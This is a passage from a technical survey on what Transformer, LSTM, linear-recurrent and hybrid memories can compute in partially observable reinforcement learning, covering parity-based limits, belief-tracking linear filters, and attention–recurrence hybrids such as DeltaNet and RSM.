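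Parity is in TC⁰, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. (Lu and colleagues write in an aside that every regular language outside the hardest class is in AC⁰. Parity is a counterexample, because fixed-depth circuits need something like majority gates to compute it.)

### A limit from small changes

Their other theorem does cover parity, and it needs no assumption about precision or complexity classes. It requires the layers that turn the feature vector into an action to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in their input causes at most a proportional change in their output. Ordinary feed-forward heads satisfy this.

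The language must also have a symbol such that, at infinitely many lengths, some strings ending in it belong to the language and others do not. If we turn a member into a non-member one symbol at a time, keeping the last symbol fixed, some single change must take the string out of the language. The strings before and after that change differ in one earlier symbol but call for opposite actions. By Hahn's lemma, their feature vectors differ by at most order 1/n, and so do the outputs of a Lipschitz head. At some length, the policy can no longer treat the two histories very differently. Lu and colleagues conclude that a Transformer can't solve the control problem at unlimited length.

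The condition is so mild that it covers even remembering the first symbol of a string, a task attention is well suited to. "Cannot solve" here means that no single fixed set of weights can give clearly different outputs at every length, so a transformer can still succeed at 1,500 steps.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the larger of two numbers isn't a Lipschitz operation, so even a tiny difference between them can determine the choice. In practice, the difference must still exceed the errors in the estimated values.

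### A Transformer that recognises parity

Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer Transformer that recognises parity at every length. The first layer weights all tokens equally, which gives k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the input length. The position code of token i contains i/n, and the feed-forward network compares this with k/n to mark position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

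The network always picks the correct answer, but usually with a probability barely above one half. With typical settings and a length of 1,000, the probability is about 0.5000004. Layer normalisation can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired, but only without the small constant that standard implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant, Hahn's lemma applies again.

The position code i/n is also awkward for a running policy, because every code changes whenever a new observation arrives. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence on n with a three-layer construction. Flipping one symbol can change the network's output substantially at any length. This is consistent with the lemma, because the position codes, and therefore the scores, are unbounded.

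Such weights are hard to find by training. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings, and none of their Transformers learned parity. When they varied the one weight responsible for computing k/n in the hand-built solution, the loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have been unlikely to find the right value.

### How far do these limits reach?

Both theorems concern histories of growing length. Hahn points out that for any fixed maximum length, some Transformer gives the right answer every time, although it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights. A 16-step window of zeros and ones, for example, has only 65,536 possible contents.

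Lu and colleagues sort existing memory tasks by difficulty. The easiest require the agent to recall a few old facts and combine them with the current observation, as in the T-Maze. Harder ones require it to work out its position from all its past moves. They know of no discrete-state POMDP benchmark that is NC¹-complete. They place robot tasks with hidden positions or velocities above the easiest level, but the circuit classes don't apply directly to continuous quantities. Many of these robot tasks also need only a few recent readings, so a limit on what attention can compute over long histories is a poor explanation for the Transformer's low scores on them.

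The experiments on strings show a difficulty that neither theorem predicts. On the cup problem with strings of 25 symbols, the Transformer did worse than the LSTM and the LRU, and making it larger helped little. A large enough Transformer could solve the problem at that length, so the difficulty was probably in learning the solution. On strings longer than those in training, the LSTM generalised best. The LRU did much better than the Transformer on parity and the cup problem, but worse at comparing the first and last symbols.

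The depth limit also disappears if the network takes its own earlier outputs as input, as in Goel and Bartlett's Kalman filter construction, because the number of sequential computations then grows with the length of the history.

### Tracking a belief with a linear memory

Lu and colleagues recommend the LRU as a compromise, but they have no proof that it can handle regular languages. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for linear memories, mentioned earlier, concerns beliefs instead. If every state has exactly one successor and no two states share one, time only moves the probabilities from state to state. The same is true of their logarithms, so

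wₖ = P wₖ₋₁ + log e(yₖ)

gives the logarithms of the belief exactly, up to normalisation. Here w contains one number per state, P is the matrix that moves each entry to the next state, and e(y) lists the probability of the observation y in each state. If a robot moves one room clockwise round a ring at every step, P shifts the entries one place and the new observation adds its evidence. If the sensor fails at random, the missing reading adds the same number to every entry, which leaves the belief unchanged apart from the shift.

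Zhao and colleagues extend the result to worlds where states merge, if the encoder also receives a few recent observations. For worlds where actions affect the state, their proof requires each action to move different states to different successors. A wall breaks this condition because a robot next to the wall and one a step away can end up in the same place.

Occasional surprises require the memory to forget. Suppose the state departs from its usual path with a probability of order ε. The filter then becomes

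wₖ = (1 − δ) P wₖ₋₁ + δ log e(yₖ)

where δ controls how quickly new evidence replaces old. If δ is too small, the filter keeps following the old path after a surprise, and if it is too large, the filter reacts to noise. With a suitable δ, the long-run probability of naming the wrong state is at most about κ ε log(1/ε), where κ is a constant that depends on the task. The best possible filter may have a smaller constant. The proof requires every observation to be possible in every state that the system keeps returning to, and different paths to produce different observation statistics over time.

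The experiment used a game with 12 positions on a ring, where the agent had a 5% chance of slipping and a 5% chance of overshooting. Eight agents were trained with PPO for each kind of memory. Agents with the hand-built linear filter quickly reached high returns, and only those with the exact belief did better. A trained linear memory needed 256 numbers instead of 12 to match a trainable version of the filter, and it still did worse than the hand-built filter.

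The guarantee weakens as the dynamics go from nearly deterministic to moderately noisy. The quantity ε log(1/ε) rises from 0.007 at ε = 0.001 to 0.046 at ε = 0.01. For the earlier valve, which changes state 10% of the time, it is 0.23, and the unknown constant could make the bound useless. A linear memory may still work well at noise levels between nearly zero and the 50% at which history becomes useless, but the theory doesn't establish how much it loses compared with the exact belief or a nonlinear recurrent network.

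### Combining attention with recurrence

Since attention retrieves precisely and recurrence can keep updating a state, several recent designs use both. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, pair softmax attention over a recent window with DeltaNet, a recurrent memory of fixed size. DeltaNet stores its memory in a matrix W and updates it with

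W ← W + β (v − W k) ⊗ k

where k is the new key after a transformation that gives it length 1, v is the new value, and ⊗ multiplies the two vectors into a matrix. The term W k is what the memory currently returns for that key, so the update corrects the stored value by a fraction β. If β may go up to 2, a value of zero can reverse the sign of what is stored. A memory that changes sign at every button press is just what parity needs.

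In one version of the hybrid, steps enter the recurrent memory only after they leave the attention window. Irie and colleagues prefer to send every step to both attention and the recurrent memory at once, because some computations that attention can't do may involve the latest inputs. In a reinforcement learning task that tests recall, a Transformer with 780 steps of context beat DeltaNet alone, but the hybrid largely closed the gap with an attention window of only 64 steps.

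*Priming* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use hybrid models for long tasks with language model agents, and have begun to train these hybrids with reinforcement learning at scale. The attention layers in a hybrid can still suffer from dilution. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a hybrid language model generalised poorly to longer texts until its attention scores were made to grow with the logarithm of position.

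*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue et al., 2026) avoids a growing attention window. Its policy, RSM, attends to a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and to four summary vectors. When the buffer is full, the network computes four new summary vectors from the old ones and the buffer, then empties the buffer. No computation attends to more than 40 vectors, which limits dilution. The number of sequential computations also grows with the length of the history, so the depth theorem doesn't apply. After 1,500 steps, information from the first buffer has passed through 46 rewrites by a three-layer network.

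The experiments compared RSM with a full-history Transformer, a GRU, a sliding window and Memo, the policy with accumulating summaries, using the same learning algorithm and three training runs each. The tasks included finding a key and a door in a dark room, and navigating a maze with unfamiliar controls. RSM was competitive at the training length of 500 steps. In 4,000-step runs on those two tasks, it maintained its performance and beat all the others, while the full-history Transformer and Memo got worse. It used 250 kilobytes of memory, about 1% of what the full history took.

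Clearing the summary removed its benefit, and replacing it with a summary from another task steered the agent towards that task, so the policy was using the summary's contents. Overwriting the summary was more stable than adding to it.
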